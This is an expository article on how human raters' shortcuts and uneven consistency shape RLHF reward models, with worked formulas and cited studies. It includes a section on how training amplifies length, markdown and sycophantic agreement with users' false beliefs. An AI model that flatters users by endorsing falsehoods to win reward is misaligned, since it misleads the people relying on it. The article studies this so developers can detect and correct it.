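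On average, these features achieved 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing, with only about four features active in any pair of answers. Movva and colleagues set that number, and it describes how the answers differ, so it doesn't show that raters consider only four things. They also removed prompts with objectively correct answers, so the results provide little evidence about whether raters check accuracy.

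Some features had large effects on their own. On LMArena, a public website where people vote on AI answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points. In Community Alignment, a dataset about people's values, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered it by 48 points. If two answers are otherwise equal, a 48-point gap means the bulleted answer wins about 74% of the time. Since it loses the rest, these raters cannot all be deciding by formatting alone. Some of them might be, while others always follow a different feature. An average over all raters cannot rule this out.

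Community Alignment records who gave each label, which allowed Movva and colleagues to estimate how much raters differ. They assumed that raters' weights on each feature follow a normal distribution. The weight on paragraphs versus lists varied most, with a standard deviation of 0.42, compared with 0.22 for the next feature. Most raters preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Differences in consistency cannot explain this split, because they change the size of a weight but not its sign. As in health economics, though, a normal distribution cannot represent a separate group, such as raters who always follow formatting.

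Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found lasting differences between raters in PRISM as well. The dataset's 1,396 participants first said in a survey how much different attributes mattered to them, then scored answers from up to four models to the same prompt. Length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey didn't ask about, predicted the scores at least as well as text-based measures of seven attributes from the survey, such as factuality and creativity.

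Raters differed especially in how much they rewarded length. Those who asked for shorter answers in their written comments rewarded length less, even when the comment came from an earlier conversation, so the differences seem to reflect real tastes. But the median rater had only six conversations, too few to estimate one person's weights well. Using personal information improved predictions of new choices by at most 0.13 percentage points.

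In the same study, people who said an attribute was important to them did not favour answers that scored higher on the text-based measure of it, but they did favour answers from models that other participants had perceived as strong on that attribute. An analyst with only the text-based measures might have concluded that raters ignored attributes they claimed to value, when the measures had failed to capture what the raters saw.

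On average, raters respond to more than surface features. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) found that correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the best predictors of which AI-written explanations people preferred. Some raters may still ignore these qualities.

### What raters say about their choices

Few developers ask raters which attributes they ignored, but some ask why they chose an answer. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had over 6,400 raters compare more than 40,000 pairs of answers and justify each choice in one or two sentences. The researchers then searched the justifications for words associated with five qualities, such as "accurate" or "missing" for correctness.

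| Quality | All HelpSteer3 justifications | Science and mathematics tasks | Older HelpSteer2 dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 49.5% | 56.5% | 66.5% |
| Correctness | 49.4% | 62.4% | 67.7% |
| Verbosity | 31.2% | 33.5% | 46.5% |
| Helpfulness | 16.5% | 17.7% | 39.2% |
| Complexity | 9.2% | 10.7% | 17.1% |
| Average length in characters | 215 | 223 | 483 |

About half the raters in the second row did not mention correctness, but some of them probably still considered it, because their justifications were limited to one or two sentences. The older dataset in the last column had no such limit, and its justifications were more than twice as long and mentioned every quality more often. The search also missed reasons that used less common words. The percentages in the first column add up to 156%, so the average justification mentioned more than one quality, which is some evidence against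 a single deciding attribute. Raters also mentioned correctness more often for science and mathematics than for tasks in general, so the qualities they consider probably depend on the task.

PRISM comes closer to the question that health economists ask. After each conversation, participants rated how much each attribute had contributed to their choice, or marked it as not applicable. In conversations without a set topic, they marked values as not applicable 21% of the time and diversity 19% of the time. These figures resemble the shares of Norwegian doctors who said they had ignored an attribute of a medicine. PRISM's figures are harder to interpret, because a rater who asks for a soup recipe may find that none of the answers has anything to do with her values.

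Written reasons do contain information about choices. Movva and colleagues had a language model compare 5,000 written explanations with the features their method found in the same pairs of answers. About 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33% for four features chosen at random from the inactive ones. Chen and colleagues found that the reasons in PRISM reflected how people perceived an answer more than its measurable features. A rater who says she chose an answer because it was informative may be describing her impression correctly without knowing that the answer's length created it.

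PreferRead's participants had to pick a single reason from a list, such as "More Accurate" or "More Concise", so someone who had weighed both accuracy and concision would appear to have decided by one attribute.

### Labelling the same pair twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether AI assistants should use what they remember about a person, measured how consistent people's preferences were by having them repeat comparisons. Participants compared two answers to one of their own earlier ChatGPT queries, one that drew on personal information and one that didn't. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called an answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

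With so few comparisons, the overall rate could plausibly be from 57% to 79%, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. Still, the gap is in the direction the logit model predicts.

The model also gives a rough idea of how noisy these choices are. If a rater's preferences stay the same and her noise is independent each time, and she picks her favourite with probability $p$, she makes the same choice twice with probability

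$$p^2+(1-p)^2.$$

This equals 68% when $p$ is 80%. Even a reward model that always identified the answer each person really preferred would then predict only about 80% of their labels. The calculation assumes that all pairs are equally difficult and leaves out participants' option to call the answers about the same.

The rate was much higher in *WORLDJEN* (Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits, 2026), a study of AI-generated videos. Seven people compared pairs of videos made from the same prompt, and one of them judged all 750 pairs twice. This rater made the same choice 89.7% of the time, while different raters agreed 66.9% of the time on average. By the formula above, this rater picked the preferred video about 95% of the time, so the log-odds were roughly twice those in the memory study.

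That doesn't mean this person's scale was twice as large, because the videos may have differed more in value than the answers did. The rater was also a co-author of the study and had to watch for at least ten seconds before voting. To compare scale between people, researchers would need several raters to judge the same pairs more than once, and would still have to allow for differences in taste.

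WorldJen also shows why a rater's stated confidence is a poor substitute for repeated labels. A rater with a background in mathematics called one video "much better" than the other in 5% of comparisons, while a rater with a background in visual art did so in 63%. Raters evidently use the words differently, so one rater's "slightly better" may be as reliable as another's "much better".

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found larger inconsistencies in PRISM. One participant scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers found 683 cases in which one person had scored nearly the same exchange twice, and counted the two scores as conflicting if they differed by at least 15 points. By this criterion, 20% of the cases conflicted, but the median rater's conflict rate was 56%. The raters with high rates must therefore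 have contributed few of the cases, and a rate based on one or two cases is very imprecise.

These are also scores for single answers, whereas a Bradley-Terry model uses only comparisons. PRISM's participants scored each answer next to others, so a person might give the same greeting 100 beside poor replies and 50 beside better ones without changing which reply they prefer.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' demographic, ideological and psychological characteristics explained almost none of their inconsistency, so a heteroskedastic logit that ties scale to such characteristics would probably achieve little. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts are, the more consistent half gave ratings 13 points higher on a 100-point scale. Consistency may therefore be correlated with taste, as it was with discounting in the American health survey. Part of the correlation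 could be an artifact of the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

### How labelling differs from a health survey

Each choice in the Dutch survey about a life-threatening illness contained only ten short phrases. The average answer in HelpSteer3 is about 1,700 characters long, so a pair has about 3,400, and the preceding conversation adds another 2,600. Raters therefore have more reason than health respondents to take shortcuts, and some attributes take much more effort to judge than others. A rater can see at a glance whether an answer uses bullet points, but may have to search the web to check a date. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people judged assertive answers to be more factual than they were, as we would expect if people treat confidence as a substitute for checking.

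A health survey also lists its attributes, while many rating tasks ask only which answer is better, so raters have to think of accuracy themselves. Since a mere reminder raised attention in Conlon's experiment, leaving attributes unnamed probably makes raters more likely to neglect them.

Written guidelines work against this kind of neglect, but they can encourage raters to decide by one attribute at a time. HelpSteer3's guidelines name the qualities to consider and allow raters to check facts with a search engine. They also rank overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then coherence. Length and complexity should normally affect the choice only if the answers tie on everything else. A rater who follows these instructions will look lexicographic whatever her own preferences are, but only partly, because overall helpfulness already combines the other qualities, which allows trade-offs.

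Paid raters may also label many more pairs than the four to 34 choices respondents made in the health surveys. The published HelpSteer3 preferences rest on at least three labels per pair, which averages to about 19 labels per rater, and some people presumably did far more. Like respondents in the Dutch valuation study, raters might improve with practice and then tire, and payment per comparison rewards hurrying. Training and selection tend to reduce shortcuts. HelpSteer3, for example, required a relevant degree for science tasks and work experience for programming tasks.

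High agreement in a published dataset is not good evidence that such measures worked. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. But they calculated it after keeping only the three labels for each pair that agreed most and dropping pairs on which even those three differed widely.

### AI models as raters

Developers also use language models to compare answers, and a model can judge the same pair on dozens of attributes without tiring. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 models judge 50,013 pairs, both overall and on each of 87 attributes. They used logistic regression to estimate how heavily each model weighted each attribute in its overall choices.

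The weights were stable within each model but differed between models. Estimates from separate halves of the data had a reliability of at least 0.91, while the average correlation between two models' weights was 0.61. Multiplying all of a model's weights by the same positive number leaves the correlation unchanged, so the models must differ in the relative weights they give to different qualities, not just in scale. Gemma-3-27B, for example, gave empathy more weight than correctness.

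The weighted sums predicted about 82% of the models' overall choices. The remaining 18% could come from noise or from rules that a weighted sum cannot represent. The study did not test for lexicographic choice or for weights of exactly zero.

Cao and colleagues also asked seven people to judge 21 pairs of answers on which the models had disagreed. The people agreed with each other 92.8% of the time about individual attributes, but only 57.6% of the time about which answer was better. Here, they mostly saw the same differences but weighed them differently. But asking about an attribute draws attention to it, so they might have overlooked some of those differences in an ordinary comparison. The attributes may also have been easy to judge. When two models disagreed about which answer was better, they agreed 92% of the time about which was more harmful, but only 64% of the time about which was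 more factually accurate.

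## What does a reward model learn when some raters ignore attributes or follow only one?

A pooled Bradley-Terry model learns a weighted average of its raters' preferences, and each rater's influence depends on how predictable her choices are. Under simplifying assumptions, this average has an exact formula, in which a rater who ignores accuracy has slightly more influence on the fitted weights than her share of the data would suggest. A rater who follows a single attribute without error has more influence still, though this influence is bounded. The harm depends on why raters ignored the attribute, what it correlates with, and how strongly the developer trains a language model on the resulting scores.

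### How the pooled model weights its raters

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives the formula. Suppose each rater scores an answer by a weighted sum of its attributes. Let the vector $\beta$ hold one rater's weights, already multiplied by her scale, and let $X$ hold the differences between two answers on each attribute. She picks the first answer with probability $\sigma(X^\top\beta)$. Raters differ in $\beta$, but the pooled model uses a single vector $b$ for all of them.

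Let $Y$ be 1 if the rater picks the first answer and 0 otherwise. The logit loss is lowest where its derivative, $-E[(Y-\sigma(X^\top b))X]$, equals zero. Replacing $Y$ by its probability gives

$$E_X\big[\sigma(X^\top b)\,X\big]=E_\beta\,E_X\big[\sigma(X^\top\beta)\,X\big].$$

Now assume that the attribute differences follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. A result called Stein's lemma then simplifies both sides. For a single standard normal attribute with density $\varphi$, it rests on the fact that $x\varphi(x)=-\varphi'(x)$. Integration by parts gives

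$$E[X g(X)]=\int g(x)\,x\,\varphi(x)\,dx=\int g'(x)\,\varphi(x)\,dx=E[g'(X)].$$

With several attributes, the lemma becomes $E[X g(X)]=\Sigma\,E[\nabla g(X)]$. Here $g(X)=\sigma(X^\top\beta)$, whose gradient is $\sigma'(X^\top\beta)\,\beta$, so the condition for the best fit turns into

$$\Sigma\,E_X[\sigma'(X^\top b)]\,b=\Sigma\,E_\beta\big[E_X[\sigma'(X^\top\beta)]\,\beta\big].$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ cancels, and the factor in front of $b$ on the left is just a positive number. Therefore

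$$b\;\propto\;E_\beta\big[w(\beta)\,\beta\big],\qquad w(\beta)=E_X[\sigma'(X^\top\beta)].$$

The logistic function has slope $\sigma'=\sigma(1-\sigma)$, so if a rater picks the first answer with probability $p$, the slope is $p(1-p)$, which is the variance of her choice. Her multiplier $w(\beta)$ is this variance averaged over all pairs. It is close to 0.25 if her choices are nearly random and close to zero if they are nearly certain, so the pooled model discounts the weights of its most predictable raters.

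### The most consistent raters still count

Aouad and colleagues go further and argue that the discount is extreme. They incorrectly state that $w(\beta)\beta$ tends to zero as the weights grow, which would mean that the model ignores the raters who care most strongly.

Take independent standard normal attributes and let $s$ be the length of the weight vector. The rater's score differences then have standard deviation $s$, and substituting $v=su$ gives

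$$w=\int\sigma'(su)\,\varphi(u)\,du=\frac1s\int\sigma'(v)\,\varphi(v/s)\,dv\;\approx\;\frac{1}{s\sqrt{2\pi}}\quad\text{for large }s,$$

because $\varphi(v/s)$ approaches $\varphi(0)=1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ and $\sigma'$ integrates to one. The multiplier does go to zero, but only as fast as one over the length of the vector it multiplies. The length of the product, which measures how hard the rater pulls on the fitted weights, rises towards 0.399. Numerical integration gives these values:

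| Length of the rater's weight vector | Multiplier | Pull (length times multiplier) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.236 | 0.118 |
| 1 | 0.207 | 0.207 |
| 2 | 0.151 | 0.303 |
| 5 | 0.075 | 0.376 |
| 10 | 0.039 | 0.393 |
| Infinite (no errors) | 0 | 0.399 |

A rater who never errs therefore has almost twice the influence on the reward model as one whose weight vector has length 1. This matters for lexicographic raters, whose choices no finite weights can describe. If their top attribute varies continuously, ties on it almost never occur, so these raters behave as if they gave it infinite weight.

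A simple example in the same paper also shows that the reward model limits some raters' influence rather than excluding them. Suppose 70% of raters prefer one option to another by 1 point, and the remaining 30% prefer the other by $M$ points. If $M$ is large, the 30% almost never pick the first option, so it wins $0.7\times0.731$, or 51%, of comparisons. If the model ignored these raters, the figure would be 73%. Their votes bring the result almost to a tie, but even a much stronger preference can't move it further. With $M=10$, the first option is worth 2.3 points less than the second to the average rater, yet the reward model scores it slightly higher. The paper's broader complaint, that strong preferences count for less than they would in an average, is therefore correct.

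### Accuracy and format

Suppose answers differ in accuracy and format, that the two differences are independent and standard normal, and that attentive raters give each attribute a weight of 1. Their weight vector $(1,1)$ has length $\sqrt2$ and a multiplier of 0.1816. Now let 20% of raters ignore accuracy, so that their weights are $(0,1)$. With only one attribute affecting their choices, their score differences are smaller and their choices noisier, and their multiplier is 0.2066. The pooled weights are then proportional to

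$$0.8\times0.1816\,(1,1)+0.2\times0.2066\,(0,1)=(0.145,\;0.187),$$

a ratio of format to accuracy of 1.28. Solving for the size of the weights as well gives about 0.75 for accuracy and 0.97 for format.

If the 20% instead decide on format alone, without error, they contribute $0.2\times0.399$ to format and nothing to accuracy. The ratio rises to 1.55, with fitted weights of about 0.83 for accuracy and 1.29 for format. The table extends the calculation to other shares of raters.

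| Share of raters with the shortcut | Ratio if they ignore accuracy, with ordinary noise | Ratio if they follow format without error | Ratio of average weights if they ignore accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.13 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| 20% | 1.28 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 1.76 | 2.46 | 1.67 |
| 60% | 2.71 | 4.30 | 2.50 |

When a fifth of raters ignore accuracy, one more unit of format offsets a loss of 1.28 units of accuracy in the reward model's score, even though the other four fifths of raters would trade the two one for one.

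### The average rater or the careful one?

Whether a fitted ratio of 1.28 is a large error depends on what the reward model is supposed to measure. One possible target is the average of the raters' actual weights. In the example, that average is 0.8 for accuracy and 1 for format, a ratio of 1.25, so the pooled model is off by less than 3%. On random pairs, the pooled model and the average weights would rank the two responses differently about 0.4% of the time. Even if nearly everyone ignored accuracy, the fitted ratio would exceed the ratio of the average weights by at most 14%.

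Another target is the deliberative reward, the score a rater would give an answer after considering every relevant attribute. If the 20% skipped the fact-checking because it was tedious, but would otherwise have given accuracy equal weight, the correct ratio is 1. The pooled model's ratio is then off by 28%, and the model misranks about 4% of random pairs. For raters who follow format without error, the figures are 55% and 7%. As more raters take either shortcut, the error in the ratio grows without limit, while the share of misranked pairs rises towards 25%.

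Health economists face the same choice when they ask whether ignoring an attribute is a shortcut or a preference. If the 20% truly don't care about accuracy, a ratio of 1.25, not 1, is a fair summary of what raters want. The average can't serve as a target when some raters follow format without error, because their weight on format is infinite and makes the ratio infinite too.

The pooled model can also differ from the raters' average weights by more than the example suggests. Aouad and colleagues construct a population in which half the raters have weights of 2 and −1 on two attributes and the other half have weights of 0 and 1. If the attributes are accuracy and length, the first half want accurate, short answers, and the second half ignore accuracy and like long ones. The average weight on length is zero. But the raters who ignore accuracy are also the ones who like long answers, and they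 have a multiplier of 0.207, compared with 0.141 for the others, so the fitted model rewards length about 23% as strongly as accuracy.

To measure the error on more realistic data, Aouad and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge pairs of chatbot answers while imitating 200 people, based on their responses to a long survey. The fitted weights pointed 63° away from the average weights, and the two ranked about 12% of pairs differently. The paper's alternative method, the sign estimator, reduced these figures to 41° and 8%. If the attributes were independent and had equal spread, an angle of 63° would imply disagreement on 35% of pairs. The observed rate was much lower, so much of the error must be in the weights of features on which the answers hardly differ. Some of the error is probably sampling error, since the model had 2,880 weights to estimate.

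### When the attributes are not normal

Real attributes are often yes-or-no or heavily skewed, and reward models aren't restricted to a weighted sum of two named qualities. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) give a result in *Distributional Preference Learning* that also covers these cases. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, including who the rater is and how carefully she read. They prove that if all pairs of answers are equally common and the model can give each answer any score, a pooled Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average probability of winning against the others.

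The rule counts how often raters prefer an answer, but not how much the choice matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college advice chatbot whose users mostly come from wealthy families. Most users slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns not to mention it, which greatly harms the few who need it.

The rule also shows that one-attribute raters have the most influence on close pairs, where attentive raters split their votes but those who follow format all vote the same way. Suppose there are only two answers, one of them 1 unit more accurate and the other 0.6 units better formatted. Attentive raters favour the accurate answer by 0.4 points, so they pick it 60% of the time. If 20% of raters follow format without error, the accurate answer wins only $0.8\times0.6$, or 48%, of comparisons and gets the lower score. The linear model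 with weights of 0.83 and 1.29 would still put it first, because it is also fitted to many pairs in which the answers differ by more. A flexible reward model trained mostly on close pairs is therefore more exposed to one-attribute raters.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can gain influence by misreporting their preferences. In the accuracy-and-format example, an attentive rater who wanted more formatting could raise her influence on the formatting weight from 0.18 to 0.40 by pretending to care only about formatting.

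### When the ignored attribute goes with a noticed one

Well-formatted answers may also tend to be more accurate. In the normal model, such a correlation barely affects the fitted weights, because $\Sigma$ cancels from the formula except for its effect on the multipliers. If 20% of raters ignore accuracy, the ratio of the format weight to the accuracy weight is 1.33 at a correlation of 0.8, instead of 1.28, and 1.23 at a correlation of −0.8.

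A positive correlation between format and accuracy makes the neglect much harder to notice. At a correlation of 0.8, a rater who looks only at format picks the more accurate answer in 80% of pairs, so she seems to care about accuracy. A reward model that gave accuracy no weight would agree with the deliberative reward on 90% of pairs. Only pairs in which format and accuracy favour different answers can reveal the neglect in either the rater or the model. Estimating the two weights as precisely as with independent attributes would take nearly three times as many labels.

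All this assumes that the reward model can detect accuracy. It can easily recognise a bulleted list but may not detect a wrong date. If it can't detect accuracy at all, its weight on format will include part of the effect of accuracy. With a correlation of 0.8, each extra unit of format comes with 0.8 units of accuracy on average, so the reward model would give format a weight of about 1.8 instead of 1, even if every rater had checked every fact.

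### Training a language model on the scores

Training a language model to raise the scores can amplify small errors in them. The ideal trained model multiplies the starting model's probability of an answer with score $r$ by $e^{r/\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is the drift penalty. If the attributes of the starting model's answers are normally distributed, the average attributes shift in proportion to $\Sigma b$, where $\Sigma$ is the attributes' covariance matrix and $b$ is the vector of weights the score gives them.

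When the attributes are independent, training on the fitted weights of 0.75 and 0.97 improves format 1.28 times as much as accuracy. Deliberative reward is less than 1% lower than it would be for a model that drifted equally far while training on the correct weights. Both attributes improve with either set of weights, so a moderate error in the trade-off rate does little harm.

The result is quite different if well-formatted answers tend to be less accurate, perhaps because the starting model writes headings instead of facts. With a correlation of −0.8, the correct weights would improve accuracy and format equally, but the fitted ratio of 1.23 improves format more than twenty times as much as accuracy. Accuracy hardly changes, so a user who needs the facts gets almost nothing from the training. The total deliberative reward is only about 4% lower, because the larger gain in format mostly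 makes up for the smaller gain in accuracy.

For an attribute that an answer either has or lacks, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive how much training changes its frequency. If a share $p$ of the starting model's answers have the attribute, ideal training changes the share by

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\kappa}$ among answers with and without the attribute, and $Z$ is the average over all answers. The factor $p(1-p)$ means that behaviours the starting model almost always or almost never shows will change little. If $p$ is 50% and the attribute simply adds 1 point to the score, training raises the share to 73% when $\kappa=1$ and to 88% when $\kappa=0.5$. Because of the exponential, a few answers with very high scores can also dominate $m_1$ when the penalty is weak. An attribute that lowers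 the average score can therefore still become more common.

Shapira and colleagues study one attribute, agreement with a user's false belief. They show that the learned reward favours agreement if raters' log-odds of preferring the agreeing answer are positive on average across pairs in which only one answer agrees. When no scores can reproduce the raters' preferences exactly, the average must also exceed a margin for the error. Because the condition depends on an average, a few pairs in which raters firmly reject the falsehood can outweigh many in which they mildly prefer it. Raters who don't check facts weaken these firm rejections. Suppose attentive raters choose a flattering falsehood 2% of the time, which is a log-odds of −3.9. If 20% of raters ignore accuracy and choose it 73% of the time, the pooled share is 16% and the log-odds are −1.6, so these raters remove more than half of the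 penalty.

Shapira and colleagues took many questions in which the user suggested something false, and generated 64 answers to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, picking the highest-scoring of several answers led to agreement more often as the number of answers grew, while on the rest it did so less often. The experiment does not show whether raters overlooked the errors, shared the misconception or liked supportive answers.

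Testing the reward model on a fixed set of answers may not reveal such problems, since training changes which answers the language model writes. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove that when a developer tries to remove a reward model's bias towards one feature, no score computed on a fixed test set can show whether the fix worked, moved the bias to a correlated feature or made answers worse. This holds even if the developer knows the true reward of every test answer. To distinguish these outcomes, the developer has to examine answers from the trained language model and track several features at once. None of the 30 published fixes they reviewed came with sufficient evidence of this kind.

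They also produced the problem in a real training run by penalizing length while training a small Llama model. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but it also expressed more confidence and got more open-ended factual questions wrong. Its score on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed, so the penalty was responsible. A developer who corrects for raters' preference for formatting could likewise reward a confident tone, if raters who ignore the facts also respond to tone.

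### Length and markdown in real labels

*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) has the best measurements of how far training amplifies raters' preferences for surface features. It uses MultiPref, a public dataset that records who gave each label. With ties removed, the dataset contained 30,847 judgments by 227 raters. In 59% of these, one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, and the longer one won 73% of the time, odds of about 2.7 to 1. In 26%, only one answer used markdown, the markup for headings, bold text and lists, and that answer won at almost the same odds.

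A pooled model has to account for these odds whatever their cause. The odds don't prove that raters took shortcuts, because a longer answer may be more complete, and Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge that it is sometimes the better one.

Ferrara and colleagues then trained language models on the labels with direct preference optimization and compared them with the models they had started from.

| Model | Average length in tokens, before and after | Share of answers with markdown, before and after |
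|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 289 → 385 | 58% → 62% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 310 → 378 | 56% → 57% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 313 → 395 | Not reported |

Answers became 22% to 33% longer, an increase far larger than the variation between repeated training runs. The changes in markdown were within that variation, which was about 5 percentage points for the Qwen model and 3 for the Llama model. Training therefore amplified length much more than markdown, even though the labels had equal odds for both.

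The factor $p(1-p)$ cannot explain why the share of answers with markdown barely changed, since the factor is nearly at its maximum when that share is 58%. With the penalty strength of 0.1 that Ferrara and colleagues used, ideal training would have raised the Qwen model's share from 58% to 79% even if the reward for markdown were only 0.1 points, a tenth of what the odds suggest. The actual training passed over the labels only about once, so it probably stopped well short of the optimum.

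The models did learn a preference for markdown, though. After training, the rewards implied by their probabilities predicted raters' choices about 7 percentage points more accurately when only one answer had markdown than when both or neither did. More training, or using those rewards to choose the best of many answers, might have made the preference visible in their answers.

Bias-adjusted direct preference optimization, the method the paper is named after, estimates how much each rater favours a feature the developer specifies and keeps that amount out of the reward. On MultiPref it removed about half of the added length. But Ferrara and colleagues prove that the labels determine only how raters' biases differ. Adding a constant to the reward for markdown and subtracting it from every rater's bias leaves the probability of every label unchanged. The developer can therefore learn from the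 labels that some raters favour markdown more than others do, but not how much of the 2.7-to-1 odds a careful rater would endorse. The developer has to decide that or find out another way, such as from a small set of labels by raters known to be unbiased.

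## When does uneven rater consistency change which answer scores higher?

Uneven consistency can leave a reward model's ranking unchanged. If raters share the same values and differ only in how consistently they choose, the fitted weights usually shrink but keep their proportions. The ranking can change when consistent raters have different values from inconsistent ones, or when some pairs of answers are harder to judge than others. It can then be wrong even if most raters pick the better answer in every pair.

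### Same values, different scale

Suppose, as in the re-weighting formula, that the score is a weighted sum of attributes whose differences follow a normal distribution. A rater's scale multiplies all her weights, so raters with the same values have weight vectors that differ only in length, and any average of these vectors points in the same direction. If half the raters have vectors of length 5 and the other half of length 0.5, the fitted vector has a length of about 1.3, less than half the average of 2.75. But its trade-off rates are still correct, and it ranks any two answers correctly.

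A model that can give each answer any score also ranks the answers correctly if all pairs are compared equally often, because a better answer then has a higher Borda count.

The order can go wrong if raters compare only some of the pairs. Suppose four answers have true scores of 2, 1.8, 0.9 and 0. Half the raters have a scale of 2 and the other half guess, so no answer can win more than 75% of the time. Raters compare the best answer only with the worst, and it wins 74% of the time, which puts it 1.05 points ahead. They compare the second-best answer only with the third-best, and the third-best also with the worst. The better answer wins 68% of the time in each of these comparisons, a lead of 0.75 points. This puts the second-best answer 1.50 points ahead of the worst, so it gets the highest score. Guessing shrinks the lead from a large gap proportionally more than the lead from a small one,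 which favors an answer linked to the worst by two small gaps over one compared with it directly.

Real preference data are even sparser, often with only one comparison per prompt, as Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) point out in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*. A reward model must therefore relate most answers to each other through the features they share. Whether uneven rater consistency changes the order of their scores then depends on which features differ between the answers in each comparison.

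### When consistent raters want something else

Now suppose half the raters give accuracy a weight of 3 and ignore tone, while the other half give tone a weight of 0.5 and ignore accuracy. With independent standard normal attributes, the multiplier in Aouad and colleagues' formula is 0.115 for the accuracy raters and 0.236 for the tone raters. The accuracy raters therefore contribute $3\times0.115=0.345$ and the tone raters $0.5\times0.236=0.118$, so the pooled model weights accuracy 2.9 times as heavily as tone.

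Two other ratios are better candidates for representing these raters. One is the ratio of their average weights, 1.5 to 0.25, or 6 to 1. The other is 1 to 1, which counts each person's taste equally, whatever the size of her weights. Which is right depends on why the accuracy raters' weights are six times as large, and two different reasons would produce the same labels. If these raters care six times as much, the average utility is a sensible target. If they care equally but judge with a sixth of the noise, the average gives them six times the influence merely for being careful.

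The pooled ratio depends on how noisy the raters are overall, so it is not a principled compromise between the two. If everyone became twice as consistent, it would fall from 2.9 to 1.85, even though nobody's values had changed. It approaches 6 when all raters are very noisy and 1 when all are almost perfectly consistent.

The difference can change which answer scores higher. For example, an answer might be 1 unit more accurate than its rival but 4 units worse in tone. Accuracy raters pick it 95% of the time and tone raters 12%, so it wins 54% of comparisons, and its average utility is 0.5 points higher than the rival's. The pooled model scores it 0.3 points lower, because its weights are about 0.8 for accuracy and 0.27 for tone. The pooled model ranks about 5% of random pairs differently from the average utility, and about 14% differently from the equal-taste ranking.

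A link between scale and taste is plausible in practice, since both the American health survey and PluriHarms showed signs of one.

### When some comparisons are harder than others

The noise level can also depend on the prompt, as in the heteroskedastic logit that Khorasani and colleagues start from. All answers to one prompt then share the same noise level, so it cannot change their order.

Uneven consistency does harm through features that the reward model uses across prompts. Suppose raters value accuracy and tone equally. Answers to technical questions differ only in accuracy, and raters judge them with a scale of 0.2. Answers in casual conversation differ only in tone, and raters judge them with a scale of 1. The reward model learns a weight of 0.2 for accuracy and 1 for tone, so it will prefer a slightly friendlier answer to a much more accurate one. The Peruvian health survey had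 a similar problem because its questions involving length of life were noisier.

If the noise differs between pairs of answers to the same prompt, even the order within the prompt can change. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, studies this case. The model there assumes that when a rater compares answers A and B,

$$\log\frac{P(A\succ B)}{P(B\succ A)}=\eta_{AB}+\lambda_{AB}\,(R_A-R_B),$$

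where $R$ is the deliberative reward. The attention multiplier $\lambda_{AB}$ is a scale that belongs to the pair. It is small if the difference between the answers takes effort to find. The default $\eta_{AB}$ covers anything that sways the choice regardless of merit, such as the order of the answers or their format.

The formula comes from the theory of rational inattention, in which a person gathers information only while it is worth the effort. If each unit of information takes effort $\kappa$, the best strategy is to choose with log-odds equal to a default tendency plus the payoff difference divided by $\kappa$. The multiplier is then $1/\kappa$, so raters respond weakly to differences that are hard to check. The theory gives this result only for a rater facing one particular state of the evidence, but Xing uses it as a simplified description of labels in general.

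Scores can reproduce such choices exactly if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of compared answers. This extends the condition for loops of three answers to any set of comparisons. The condition is necessary because the scores cancel in a sum such as $(r_A-r_B)+(r_B-r_C)+(r_C-r_A)$. It is sufficient because we can set one answer's score to zero and score every other answer by adding up the log-odds along any chain of comparisons that leads to it, and every chain will give the same score.

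Multipliers that differ between pairs generally fail this test, while a single multiplier for all pairs passes because it only rescales the scores. The test cannot detect the problem in data with one comparison per prompt, because such data contain no cycles of answers.

### Every majority right, the ranking wrong

Xing gives an example with no defaults and three answers, A, B and C, whose deliberative rewards are 2, 1 and 0. A could be a long technical answer that is hard to compare with anything, while B and C could be short and similar, so that C's mistake is obvious beside B. The table shows one version of the example, with the Bradley-Terry model fitted to the same number of comparisons of each pair.

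| Pair | True gap | Attention multiplier | Raters who pick the better answer | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 1 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

In every pair, most raters pick the better answer, yet the fitted scores are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, which puts B first. This ranking follows the Borda count, or average win rate, which is 60% for A and 64% for B because B beats C so clearly. That clear win raises B's estimated quality, although it mostly reflects how easy C's mistake was to see.

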